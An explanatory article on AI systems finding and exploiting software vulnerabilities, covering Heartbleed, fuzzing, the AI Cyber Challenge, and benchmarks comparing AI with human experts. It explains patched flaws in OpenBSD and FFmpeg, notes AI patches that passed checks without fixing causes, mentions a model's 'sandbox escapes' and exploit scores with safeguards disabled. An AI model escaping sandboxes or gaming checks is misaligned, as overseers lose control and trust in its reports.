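# AI-Driven Attack and AI Code Auditing: Can Software Defence Keep Up?

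## What is a software vulnerability, and why might AI start an arms race over it?

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to make the program do something its owner forbids, such as reveal a password or run the attacker's own instructions. NIST's *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, similarly defines it as a "security flaw, glitch, or weakness found in software code" that an attacker could exploit. A bug that makes a program print the wrong date is not a vulnerability unless someone can gain from the error. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability.

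For most of the history of computing, finding such mistakes took skilled people and a lot of time. AI systems now do part of this work. Google's Big Sleep agent found its first real-world vulnerability in late 2024, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI. The same ability can help developers repair programs and attackers break into them, which is why people have begun to speak of an arms race.

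### A missing length check

For example, a small program might let one computer check that another is still connected. The user sends a word and a number giving its length, and the program sends the word back.

```
receive word and n
copy n characters from memory, starting at the first letter of word
send the copy to the user
```

Someone who sends "apple" and 5 gets back "apple", but someone who sends "apple" and 500 also gets the next 495 characters in memory, which might include another user's password. The programmer assumed that the number would always match the length of the word. One more line of code fixes this by discarding any request where the number is larger than that length.

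This is a simplified version of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software library that many of the world's websites used to encrypt their connections. In its advisory of 7 April, OpenSSL (2014) attributed the flaw to "a missing bounds check" that could reveal up to 64k of memory. The limit exists because the message format has the sender state the length in two bytes, which cannot express a number above 65,535. An attacker could get more by repeating the request, as US-CERT noted in the US government's alert, *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*.

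The returned data could include login details and the private keys with which a website proves its identity, so a thief might read other people's mail or pose as the site. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimated that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially open to attack. As examples of the resulting harm, *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) mentions hijacked accounts on the British parenting site Mumsnet and a breach at a US hospital company, Community Health Systems, that affected an estimated 4.5 million patients.

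Heartbleed was a failure of memory safety. A memory-safe language prevents a program from reading or writing memory it should not touch, but C, the language OpenSSL is written in, does not. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler and Görz, 2025) attributes over 70% of the vulnerabilities in critical software to memory-safety errors.

### From the first line of code to the last patch

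Heartbleed is also a good example of a vulnerability's life cycle, because Durumeric and colleagues reconstructed its timeline. Programmers added the faulty code to OpenSSL on 31 December 2011, and the project released it on 14 March 2012. For two years nobody reported the flaw. Throughout that time Heartbleed was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's developers don't know about and so haven't fixed. The term covers both flaws that nobody has noticed and flaws that an attacker has found and kept secret, and outsiders can't tell the two apart.

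Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014. Google repaired its own servers that day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. On 2 April, engineers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found the flaw independently. Because of such rediscovery, the finder of a vulnerability can never be sure that no one else has found it. When the OpenSSL team learned that two groups had the flaw, it decided to release a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The patch was a few lines long. In an open-source project, the people who write or approve such changes are called maintainers, and they are often volunteers. According to Wheeler, OpenSSL then had one person working on it full-time.

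Google and Codenomicon were both practising coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the maintainer and publishes details only after an agreed time. The period of secrecy, in which the maintainer prepares the patch, is called the embargo. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such reports, supports this approach because announcing a problem without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy arrives. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes an ongoing dispute over how long the embargo should last, in which software companies say it is irresponsible to publish before a patch exists and finders accuse the companies of irresponsibly taking too long to produce one.

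Embargoes also leak, or favour the well connected. The internet company CloudFlare learned privately of Heartbleed on 31 March, a day before the OpenSSL team did. Cisco and the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, learned of it at the same time as the general public and attackers.

Heartbleed became public on 7 April with a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, numbered CVE-2014-0160. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the entry, gives a short description, the affected versions and a severity score of 7.5, which counts as high. The parties usually reserve a CVE number early in the embargo, according to Radical Notion's *What is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD)?*, so it can circulate before anyone outside knows what it refers to.

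From that day Heartbleed was an n-day, a vulnerability that is publicly known and usually fixed, but still present wherever the fix has not been installed. Durumeric and colleagues saw no sign that anyone exploited it before publication in network traffic recorded at four sites. Attempts began less than 24 hours afterwards and eventually came from almost 700 sources.

The most popular sites were patched fastest. Within 48 hours the operators of the top 500 had all installed the patch, but 11% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Progress stalled after about two weeks, and 3% remained vulnerable almost two months on. When the researchers wrote to operators who had not yet acted, patching rose by 47% compared with operators they had not yet contacted, so part of the delay was due to operators not knowing about the problem. Patching also didn't protect a site whose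 private key had already leaked. That site needed a new key and a new certificate, the document that confirms the key belongs to the site. Of the sites still vulnerable after 48 hours, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old key, so the new certificate did not protect them if that key had leaked.

CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* treats this last stage as separate from disclosure. The separation makes sense because finding and reporting a flaw involves a researcher and a maintainer, while every operator of an affected machine has to install the patch.

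### How people searched before AI

Code review is the oldest method. A programmer reads another programmer's code before it goes into use, or sometimes long after. Mehta's team found Heartbleed this way. A human reader can understand what the code is for, which no simple tool can, but attention is limited and a missing check is easy to overlook because there is nothing on the page to see. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues note in *Less is More* that developers often miss even well-known and easily detectable vulnerabilities during review. They point to early evidence that reviewers' attitudes and habits are a significant cause, which suggests that many reviewers are not looking for security problems.

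In static analysis, a program examines code without running it and looks for suspicious patterns, such as a number from an untrusted source that reaches a memory operation unchecked. Most of these tools miss some flaws because they rely on rules of thumb, since a complete analysis of ordinary code would take too long or need too much human help. According to Wheeler, the commercial tools Coverity, Klocwork and CodeSonar would not have caught Heartbleed in normal use because OpenSSL's code was too convoluted for them. CodeSonar's makers had an analysis that could find it, but had left it disabled because it was too slow in practice.

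Heartbleed was not unusual in this respect. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) reports earlier measurements, including one by Lipp and colleagues, in which C analysers missed 47–80% of 192 real vulnerabilities, and one by Li and colleagues, in which seven Java tools combined missed 70.9%. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 analysers and found that the developers of only 11.8% claimed to have detected even one exploitable vulnerability. The tools concentrate on low-level coding mistakes and give little coverage to insecure design, where the code does what its author intended but the intended behaviour is unsafe.

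Fuzzing means testing a program by feeding it many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Barton Miller developed it at the University of Wisconsin in 1988. Nobody has to work out the right answer for each input, because a crash is wrong whatever the input was. But a fuzzer finds only bugs that its inputs trigger and that it can detect. It can't try every input, since Wheeler calculates that doing so for a program that just adds two 64-bit numbers would take 13.5 sextillion years on one processor. Ordinary fuzzers also missed Heartbleed, because it read too much memory, which usually causes no crash, unlike overwriting memory. Codenomicon found it with a new extension to its fuzzing tool. In 2015 Hanno Böck paired a free fuzzer with a memory checker, which forces a crash at any illegal read, and found Heartbleed in six hours on modest hardware.

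Hassler and Görz ran 13 fuzzers and five static analysers on over 100 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The fuzzers found much the same flaws as one another, but these were almost entirely different from the flaws the analysers found. A team that uses five fuzzers and no analyser may therefore be less safe than it thinks.

In a "bug bounty" programme, a company publishes rules and prices, and pays outsiders for the vulnerabilities they report. This attracts people who think like attackers. Judging from incentives rather than measurements, it probably also leaves gaps where rewards are low, because a hunter earns nothing for establishing that a file is clean, and a volunteer project with no prize fund may attract nobody. A newer problem is that anyone with a language model can produce a plausible but entirely false report in seconds, as *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive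 Security* (2026) observes, while an expert may need hours or days to reject it.

### The arms race

Whether better searching helps attackers or defenders more is a question about the offence-defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, traces the idea to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who proposed it in 1978 as a way of judging how likely conflict is. An old rule of thumb for land war is that an invader needs three times the defender's numbers. Lohn finds no consensus on who has the advantage in computing, though it is commonly believed to be the attacker. Scholars also use the phrase for the damage that attacks do, or for the leverage they give one state over another. Even the definition by cost is hard to apply, because estimates of what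 an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million. Lohn thinks it is more useful to ask which way AI will push the balance than to settle where it stands.

Before today's AI systems existed, people were already asking whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held its Cyber Grand Challenge, a ten-hour contest with a $2 million prize in which AI systems attacked one another's programs and defended their own (Harvard Magazine, *Prepare for AI Hackers*). The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, predicted that AI would discover new vulnerabilities "both by the offense to exploit and by the defense to patch". He expected defence to gain more, because slow human labour limited it more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense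 Balance*, were more cautious, and thought automated discovery might help attackers first and defenders only later, once defenders could find every vulnerability.

Some have since taken a firmer position. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost, including obscure systems that were once not worth attacking, and that defenders need AI with the same offensive skills. The Schneier on Security essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) takes a deliberately optimistic view of the same race.

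The scenario tends to arrive as a single argument, but it contains three claims:

1. AI finds flaws that human engineers and reviewers miss.
2. Software secured by people alone therefore cannot resist AI-driven attack, meaning attack in which an AI system does most of the work of finding or exploiting flaws.
3. Defenders must therefore check their code with AI at least as strong as the attackers' AI.

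The first claim can be true even if the other two are false. It is also the easiest to test, by running an AI system on old, well-tested code and seeing whether the maintainers confirm what it reports. But a bug that people have missed may still be one that their own methods could find. Everyone missed Heartbleed for two years, and then a free fuzzer found it in an afternoon.

The second claim requires much more than the existence of flaws. An attacker has to reach a flaw and have a working exploit for it before somebody installs a patch, and the attack has to be worth the effort and expense. A program with dozens of flaws may still withstand attack if other barriers keep attackers from reaching them. Engineers can also prevent a whole class of flaws by choosing a memory-safe language, or use formal verification, which is a mathematical proof, checked step by step by a computer, that code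 meets a written specification. If they have done this well, even an AI that reads code far better than any human reviewer may find no flaws of that kind to exploit.

Even if the second claim holds, the third does not follow. Defenders can use an AI auditor, an AI system that searches code for vulnerabilities and sometimes proposes patches. Because they can run it before release, often with source code and design documents that the attacker lacks, it might find the same flaws sooner than the attacker's AI even if it is weaker. It is equally possible that defenders need to match the attacker's AI but that doing so is far from enough. For example, a free fix for Heartbleed was available from 7 April 2014, but no auditor, however strong, could have installed it on servers whose operators did nothing.

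## How does an AI system find a vulnerability?

An AI system looks for vulnerabilities in roughly the way a human researcher does. It reads code, guesses what might be wrong, and runs the program to test the guess. The main difference is scale, since thousands of copies can do this at once. One of the best-documented examples is Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff used it.

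### From a codebase to a report

The researchers put the program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection. They then give the model what is essentially the instruction "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model works as an agent, meaning it can run commands, look at the results and choose the next step.

A large program is too long to examine all at once, so the system first decides where to look. Carlini and colleagues have the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that checks passwords or interprets data from the internet might get a 5. Separate copies of the model then examine one file each, starting with the highest-rated. Giving each copy a different file also stops hundreds of copies from finding the same bug. OpenAI's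 *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a similar division of labour for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. "Scout" agents pick the targets and "analyst" agents examine them.

The model then forms a hypothesis. For the echo program in the Heartbleed example, the hypothesis might be that the number can be larger than the length of the word. To test this, the model would send a short word with a large number. If nothing happens, it can add logging, step through the program with a debugger, or give up and try another idea. Each copy of the model ends by reporting either no bug or a bug with an input that triggers it.

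Many inputs trigger the same flaw, so the system has to discard duplicates. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the seven systems that reached the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest. One system produced over 1,200 crashing inputs for a single vulnerability before it ran out of resources and crashed. Most systems compare details of the crash, such as where in the code it happened. If the comparison is too coarse, the system discards real findings. One program in the contest had five separate flaws in the same function, differing only by line number, and some filters treated them as one.

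A fresh copy of Mythos Preview then checks whether each reported bug is real and important, filtering out valid bugs that affect almost nobody. The model also rates severity, and human experts who reviewed 198 of its reports agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for securing important software, reports less favourable results from a larger review. Of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed that only 62% belonged in those categories.

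People still do much of the work after that. Anthropic's staff or an outside security firm reproduce the flaw, rate it again, check whether a fix already exists, and write a detailed report for the maintainers.

The system may also propose a patch. The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge all used some version of the same loop. A model works out the cause of the flaw and writes a patch, then the system rebuilds the program and reruns the input that triggered the flaw. Most systems also ran the project's own tests. If anything fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

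### Why an automatic judge matters

Language models can produce convincing descriptions of flaws that don't exist. An automatic check avoids this problem because nobody has to rely on the description. For memory-safety flaws, the check is usually done by a memory checker, like the one Böck used to find Heartbleed. The model can then guess wrong 99 times and report only the hundredth guess, which the checker confirmed. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory-safety flaws partly for this reason, and mention that Mozilla confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier Claude model.

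The check that decides whether a finding is real has to be set up correctly. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one flaw caused a crash only the second time the program ran, so systems that ran each test once discarded valid findings. The usual memory checker could not detect another flaw, an arithmetic overflow, and only one team ran the checker that could.

Causing a crash can also confirm a flaw much more easily than failing to cause one can rule it out. The contest organisers sent the teams 13 warnings like those static analysers produce, eight of them real and five false. Three teams mainly matched the warnings to crashes they had already caused. They therefore had no way to reject a false warning, and the winning team wrongly matched crashes to two of the false ones. Two teams that mainly let a language model decide could judge every warning, but they got only ten and nine of the 13 right.

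Business logic errors are harder still to find. Suppose a shop's website lets customers use the same voucher twice. The program runs as written, without crashing or misusing memory. This is a vulnerability only if the shop's owner intended each voucher to work once, and perhaps nobody wrote that down. A model can guess the intention from comments, documentation and function names, but someone who knows the shop's rules has to confirm it.

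In some cases in between, the rule is clear enough to turn into a test. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, that would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. A test can confirm this flaw without a memory checker by seeing whether the library accepts a forged certificate. Many flaws in Java programs come from passing untrusted input to a dangerous function, and some teams in the contest extended their checkers to detect this.

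Published counts of AI-found flaws therefore probably overrepresent the kinds that a machine can confirm. If a count includes few business-logic flaws, that is weak evidence that the software has few of them.

### How this differs from fuzzing

A fuzzer may keep the inputs that reach new parts of the program and vary them further, but it doesn't need information about what the program is for. A language model can instead read the code, work out what would break it, and build an input that does.

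Mythos Preview, for example, found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use. A common video format divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The entries in the table can't go above 65,535, and the programmers used 65,535 to mean "no slice". This works for ordinary video, which has only a few slices per frame. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last slice is number 65,535, the same value that means "no slice". FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of the picture and writes outside its memory.

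Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, as Anthropic noted when it announced the programme. Ordinary input doesn't trigger the flaw, and nothing steers a fuzzer towards a frame with 65,536 slices. A reader who sees both the size of the table and the special number can work out that such a frame is worth trying. The flaw was not especially dangerous, though, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

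Zhang and colleagues measured the difference more systematically. They ran an ordinary fuzzer on the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted for the contest final, for up to six hours at a time and with three attempts at each. It found 34. The competing AI systems found 22 that it had missed, and there were several reasons for this:

- Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges where the system knew which code had recently changed, so a model could read the change and aim at it directly.
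- Some flaws needed an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with a form inside it, which random changes almost never produce.
- Others lay behind a condition, such as a compressed or specially encoded value, that a model could work out from the code.

The fuzzer found 30 of 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java programs. Both methods missed two flaws in curl, a data-transfer program, that required encryption or similar calculations. The models kept getting these calculations wrong. Most of the teams combined the two methods, and even a model's failed attempts gave the fuzzer useful starting points.

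### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is a free operating system with a reputation for security, and many firewalls and routers run it. The flaw that Mythos Preview found was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that computers use to deliver data over the internet completely and in the right order.

In TCP the sender numbers the bytes and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive. In 1998 OpenBSD added a feature that lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges. If bytes 1–10 and 15–20 have arrived, the sender needs to resend only 11–14. The sender keeps a list of these missing ranges, called holes. Each new acknowledgement can shrink a hole, delete it, or add another at the end of the list.

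The code checked that the end of an acknowledged range was sensible, but didn't check the start. This mistake was normally harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

The step that adds a hole had another mistake. The code attaches the new hole to the last one in the list. If the same acknowledgement has just deleted the only hole, there is nothing to attach the new one to, and the attempt crashes the machine. This seemed impossible, because no ordinary number could meet both conditions for the start of the range. It has to be at or before the beginning of the hole for the hole to be deleted, and after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which is further along than the hole, for a new one to be added.

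TCP sequence numbers have 32 bits, so after 4,294,967,295 they start again at 0, much as a clock goes from 12 back to 1. To decide whether *a* came before *b*, OpenBSD calculated *a* − *b* as a signed 32-bit number and checked whether the result was negative. This gives the right answer as long as the two numbers are less than 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) apart. Numbers in genuine traffic are always that close. At a distance of exactly 2³¹ the order is ambiguous, just as 12 on a clock is as far before 6 as after it.

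Because the code never checked the start of the range, an attacker could supply a number about half the cycle away from the real ones. The code then treated the start of the range as both before the hole and after the highest acknowledged byte, so it deleted the only hole and tried to attach a new one to the deleted one. This let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine over TCP crash it. OpenBSD's developers have since patched the flaw.

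People probably missed the flaw for so long because they had to consider the missing check, the unsafe step and the wrap-around together to see it. A reviewer who noticed the missing check could correctly conclude that it was harmless by itself, and one who noticed the unsafe step could conclude, almost correctly, that the program would never reach it. To trigger the flaw, a fuzzer would have needed a live connection with exactly one hole in the list, and then a number from a narrow range out of more than four billion possible values. Nothing visible goes wrong until all these conditions are met, so the fuzzer would probably have had no sign that it was getting close.

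Carlini and colleagues ran their search on OpenBSD a thousand times, for a total of under $20,000. The search produced several dozen findings, of which this flaw was the most critical. The run that found it cost under $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Anyone looking for a flaw like this should therefore budget for the whole search, which still costs much less than a skilled researcher's annual salary.

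### The AI Cyber Challenge

Anthropic chose which of its findings to describe in detail. A contest with planted flaws gives a better idea of how often such systems fail, because the organisers know what there is to find. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was the successor to its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, but used real open-source programs instead of specially built ones. In the August 2025 final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws themselves, drawing on old vulnerabilities, so that the models couldn't rely on memorised answers.

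Together the systems examined 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA originally announced 77% and 61% because it had mistakenly counted 70 planted flaws, and people still quote those figures. In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. The final's percentages combine the results of seven teams, so a defender who ran only one of the systems should expect lower rates.

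DARPA also put the average cost at $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any correct crashing input, patch, verdict on a warning, or report linking these together as a success, so $152 is not the cost of finding one vulnerability. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted flaws and the 18 genuine ones that DARPA says they also found. That figure is probably too high for a single system, since the seven teams often found the same flaws. Zhang and colleagues later put the number of genuine flaws at 25, in ten projects.

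The final score depended as much on reliability as on skill at finding flaws. Team Atlanta won with 393 points to the runner-up's 219, largely because its system kept running while others, including those in second and third place, stopped partway through. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

Patches were harder to judge than discoveries. When Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI agents, 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's passed every automatic check but proved wrong when people read them. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. One patch to an image library prevented the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Testing that a particular crash is gone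 doesn't show that the program still does everything it should, which requires separate tests.

### Does the model or the workflow matter more?

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University presented work with undergraduate students on finding flaws in the Linux kernel. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, by Tony Anscombe of the security firm ESET, summarises the talk. The team compared its results with a Washington Post report that Mythos had found 479 vulnerabilities in the kernel. With OpenAI's earlier GPT models, the team found about 300. It attributed the gap to the workflow around Mythos, meaning how a system divides up the search, tests guesses and passes on results. When the team built similar workflows around three GPT models, the total rose to about 600. After it trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities,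 the total reached about 1,000.

The rise from 300 to 600 is the most useful comparison, because the same team searched the same software with GPT models both times. It suggests that a good workflow can make up for a weaker model, at least in the number of flaws found. But it's unclear from the summary how much computing each stage used, or whether the later totals include the earlier findings. If they do, part of the increase may just come from searching for longer. The comparison with Mythos is even weaker, because the two groups may have spent different amounts and counted different things as vulnerabilities.

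Other counts of flaws in the same kernel vary widely depending on what is counted. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that a single $1.2 million run of its own system had found 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives the cost as roughly $1,280 per flaw, using a model that OpenAI had not released. The system reproduced 1,724 flaws in total but could build a working exploit for only 948 of them, according to *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026). A third of the flaws were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026), so fewer were new discoveries. Microsoft's researchers counted more strictly. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) lists 59 reports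 to the kernel's maintainers, which had led to 33 CVEs and 38 accepted fixes.

Evidence also suggests that the model matters. Carlini and colleagues ran several models on the same large collection of open-source programs, and Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes as the older Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI likewise lists "Stronger models find more vulnerabilities" among its findings. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how the security researcher Sean Heelan found a zero-day in the Linux kernel in 2025 using OpenAI's o3 model with no workflow or tools. But Heelan was already auditing the affected component, so a person had decided where to look.

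Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second in the AI Cyber Challenge, avoided the most expensive reasoning models. Its engineers believed a mid-range model would be enough if they split the problem into small, well-defined parts.

The most likely explanation is that the model and the workflow do different jobs. The workflow determines how much of the code the model examines and whether a correct guess gets reported, but it can't do much for a model that never makes the right guess. Finding the OpenBSD flaw required connecting two apparently harmless mistakes with an oddity of 32-bit arithmetic, and we can't tell from the Arizona State totals how many of the thousand flaws were that subtle. Attackers and defenders without access to the strongest model can probably still find a great many of the more ordinary flaws by using an older model with a better workflow.

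## How do AI systems compare with human security experts?

AI systems now appear to do some security work about as well as human experts, and for less money. Few studies have given people and AI the same task, so it is hard to say how much. The answer also depends on whether the task is to find a flaw, exploit it, or carry an attack through a network. Finding a flaw may involve only making a program crash. An exploit has to make the program do something useful to the attacker, such as run a command. An intruder in a company's network has to move from machine to machine, often taking dozens of steps in the right order, and recover when a step fails.

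### Finding flaws

CyberGym, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems) from the University of California, Berkeley, tests whether AI systems can reproduce known flaws in 188 open-source projects. As recently as 2025, AI systems found only about 2% of these flaws, according to NYU's *AI agents are getting better at writing code*, though they also found 17 new bugs, including 15 zero-days.

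Newer tests are closer to real security research. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built its FrontierCyber benchmark from current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Each challenge gives the model a goal that the testers can verify. Some challenges require finding a new vulnerability and others require exploiting a known one in a realistic set-up, so the score combines both skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

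| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the predicted difficulty levels are a poor guide to what is difficult for AI. Irregular gives no human scores, so we can't tell whether a good human team would have solved more than 86 challenges in the same time, or any of the Elite ones. Some of the successes were still serious. For example, Astra found a zero-day vulnerability in a widely used open-source database that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server.

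Tests that use planted flaws can make AI look better than it is. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested models on both planted and genuine flaws, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine leading models scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. One of them analysed the right component correctly but decided it was safe. However, Booz Allen also wrote that Anthropic's leading models spotted the flaw and that Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it, so the zeros may reflect the scoring method. The difference between the two results is still a reason for caution about the AI Cyber Challenge, whose headline success rate was for planted flaws.

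An expert's report is also valuable because it is usually right. Reviewers often disagreed with Mythos Preview's severity ratings but confirmed 90.6% of the flaws as real, Anthropic reported in May 2026. Cloudflare used the model to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, and its team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. This is one of the few direct comparisons with people, but it is a customer's impression, published by the model's developer without figures for either the model or the testers. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the newest model in the series, Mythos 5.2, is better still at finding vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's own tests.

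AI systems may also find a different mix of flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers disclosures from January 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI is measurably changing the types of vulnerabilities that people disclose. Half of the flaws it identifies as probably found by AI allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker remotely run their own code on someone else's machine. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that the share was 26% among flaws found by other means.

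This doesn't show that AI is better than people at finding dangerous flaws in the same code. The comparison group includes all flaws found without AI, in every kind of software. Google attributes the result to research programmes pointing their AI agents at infrastructure and at the boundaries between users with different privileges, where flaws tend to be serious. Human experts sent to the same places might find a similar share of dangerous flaws. The count of AI-found flaws is also incomplete, because CVE entries have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE.

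Google's risk ratings also make the difference look smaller. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws as low risk and 58% as medium, compared with 69% and 28% of the others. About 3% of each group was rated higher, so the AI-found flaws were no more likely to be among the most dangerous.

Attackers exploit some AI-discovered flaws. An AI agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its publication. But CyberScoop reports that the security firm VulnCheck found attackers were no more or less likely to exploit AI-discovered flaws than others in the first half of 2026. Even a real difference would be hard to detect, since Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of vulnerabilities disclosed that year.

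### Turning flaws into exploits

Two academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, measure how well a model can turn flaws into working exploits. Mythos Preview led both in May 2026. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's figures in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. On ExploitGym it scored 42.4%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 30.3% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 22.0%. The comparison included no Google model. OpenAI obtained its highest scores with the public version's safeguards switched off, so they don't measure what an ordinary customer can get the model to do.

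OpenAI's figures also include a row labelled "ExploitBench (June-August 2026)", on which Astra scored 39.0%, far below its perfect score. The label probably means that these tasks use flaws from those three months. If so, Astra may have done better on the older flaws because its training data included them, or even published exploits for them. The newer flaws may also be harder. Either way, 39% is probably the better guide to how Astra would do with a newly disclosed flaw.

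Memorised answers can't explain all of Astra's results, because it also found and exploited zero-days in Irregular's tests. One was in a common browser's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. Astra's exploit ran its own code inside the browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that normally keeps such code away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

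Attackers often have only the compiled program without its source code, so they have to work out what it does from the machine instructions. On SRE-Bench, which tests this skill, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

None of these scores comes with a human score for comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, comes somewhat closer to a human comparison by sorting its shorter tasks by how much experience they normally require. According to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an apprentice task suits someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, a practitioner task three to ten years, and an expert task more than ten. The tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, and related skills such as breaking encryption.

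No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. This score doesn't show how the model compares with human experts, because the levels describe the experience a task typically calls for, and people with that experience might score 50% or 95%. There are also few expert tasks, with only eight in a 70-task version of the test that the institute uses for comparisons with older models.

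### Carrying an attack through a network

The institute builds simulated computer networks, called "cyber ranges", to test whole attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four separate parts of a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the entire network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

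Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The average overstates how close Mythos Preview usually came to finishing, because the later steps seem to take longer. In an earlier study by the AI Security Institute, the best run by any model also completed 22 steps, but the institute estimated that these would take an expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. It has since put the total at 20 hours, so the human figure is a rough estimate.

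Mythos Preview at first failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office computers before reaching the equipment. According to Anthropic, it had completed that range too by late May. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took the lead on The Last Ones that summer, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

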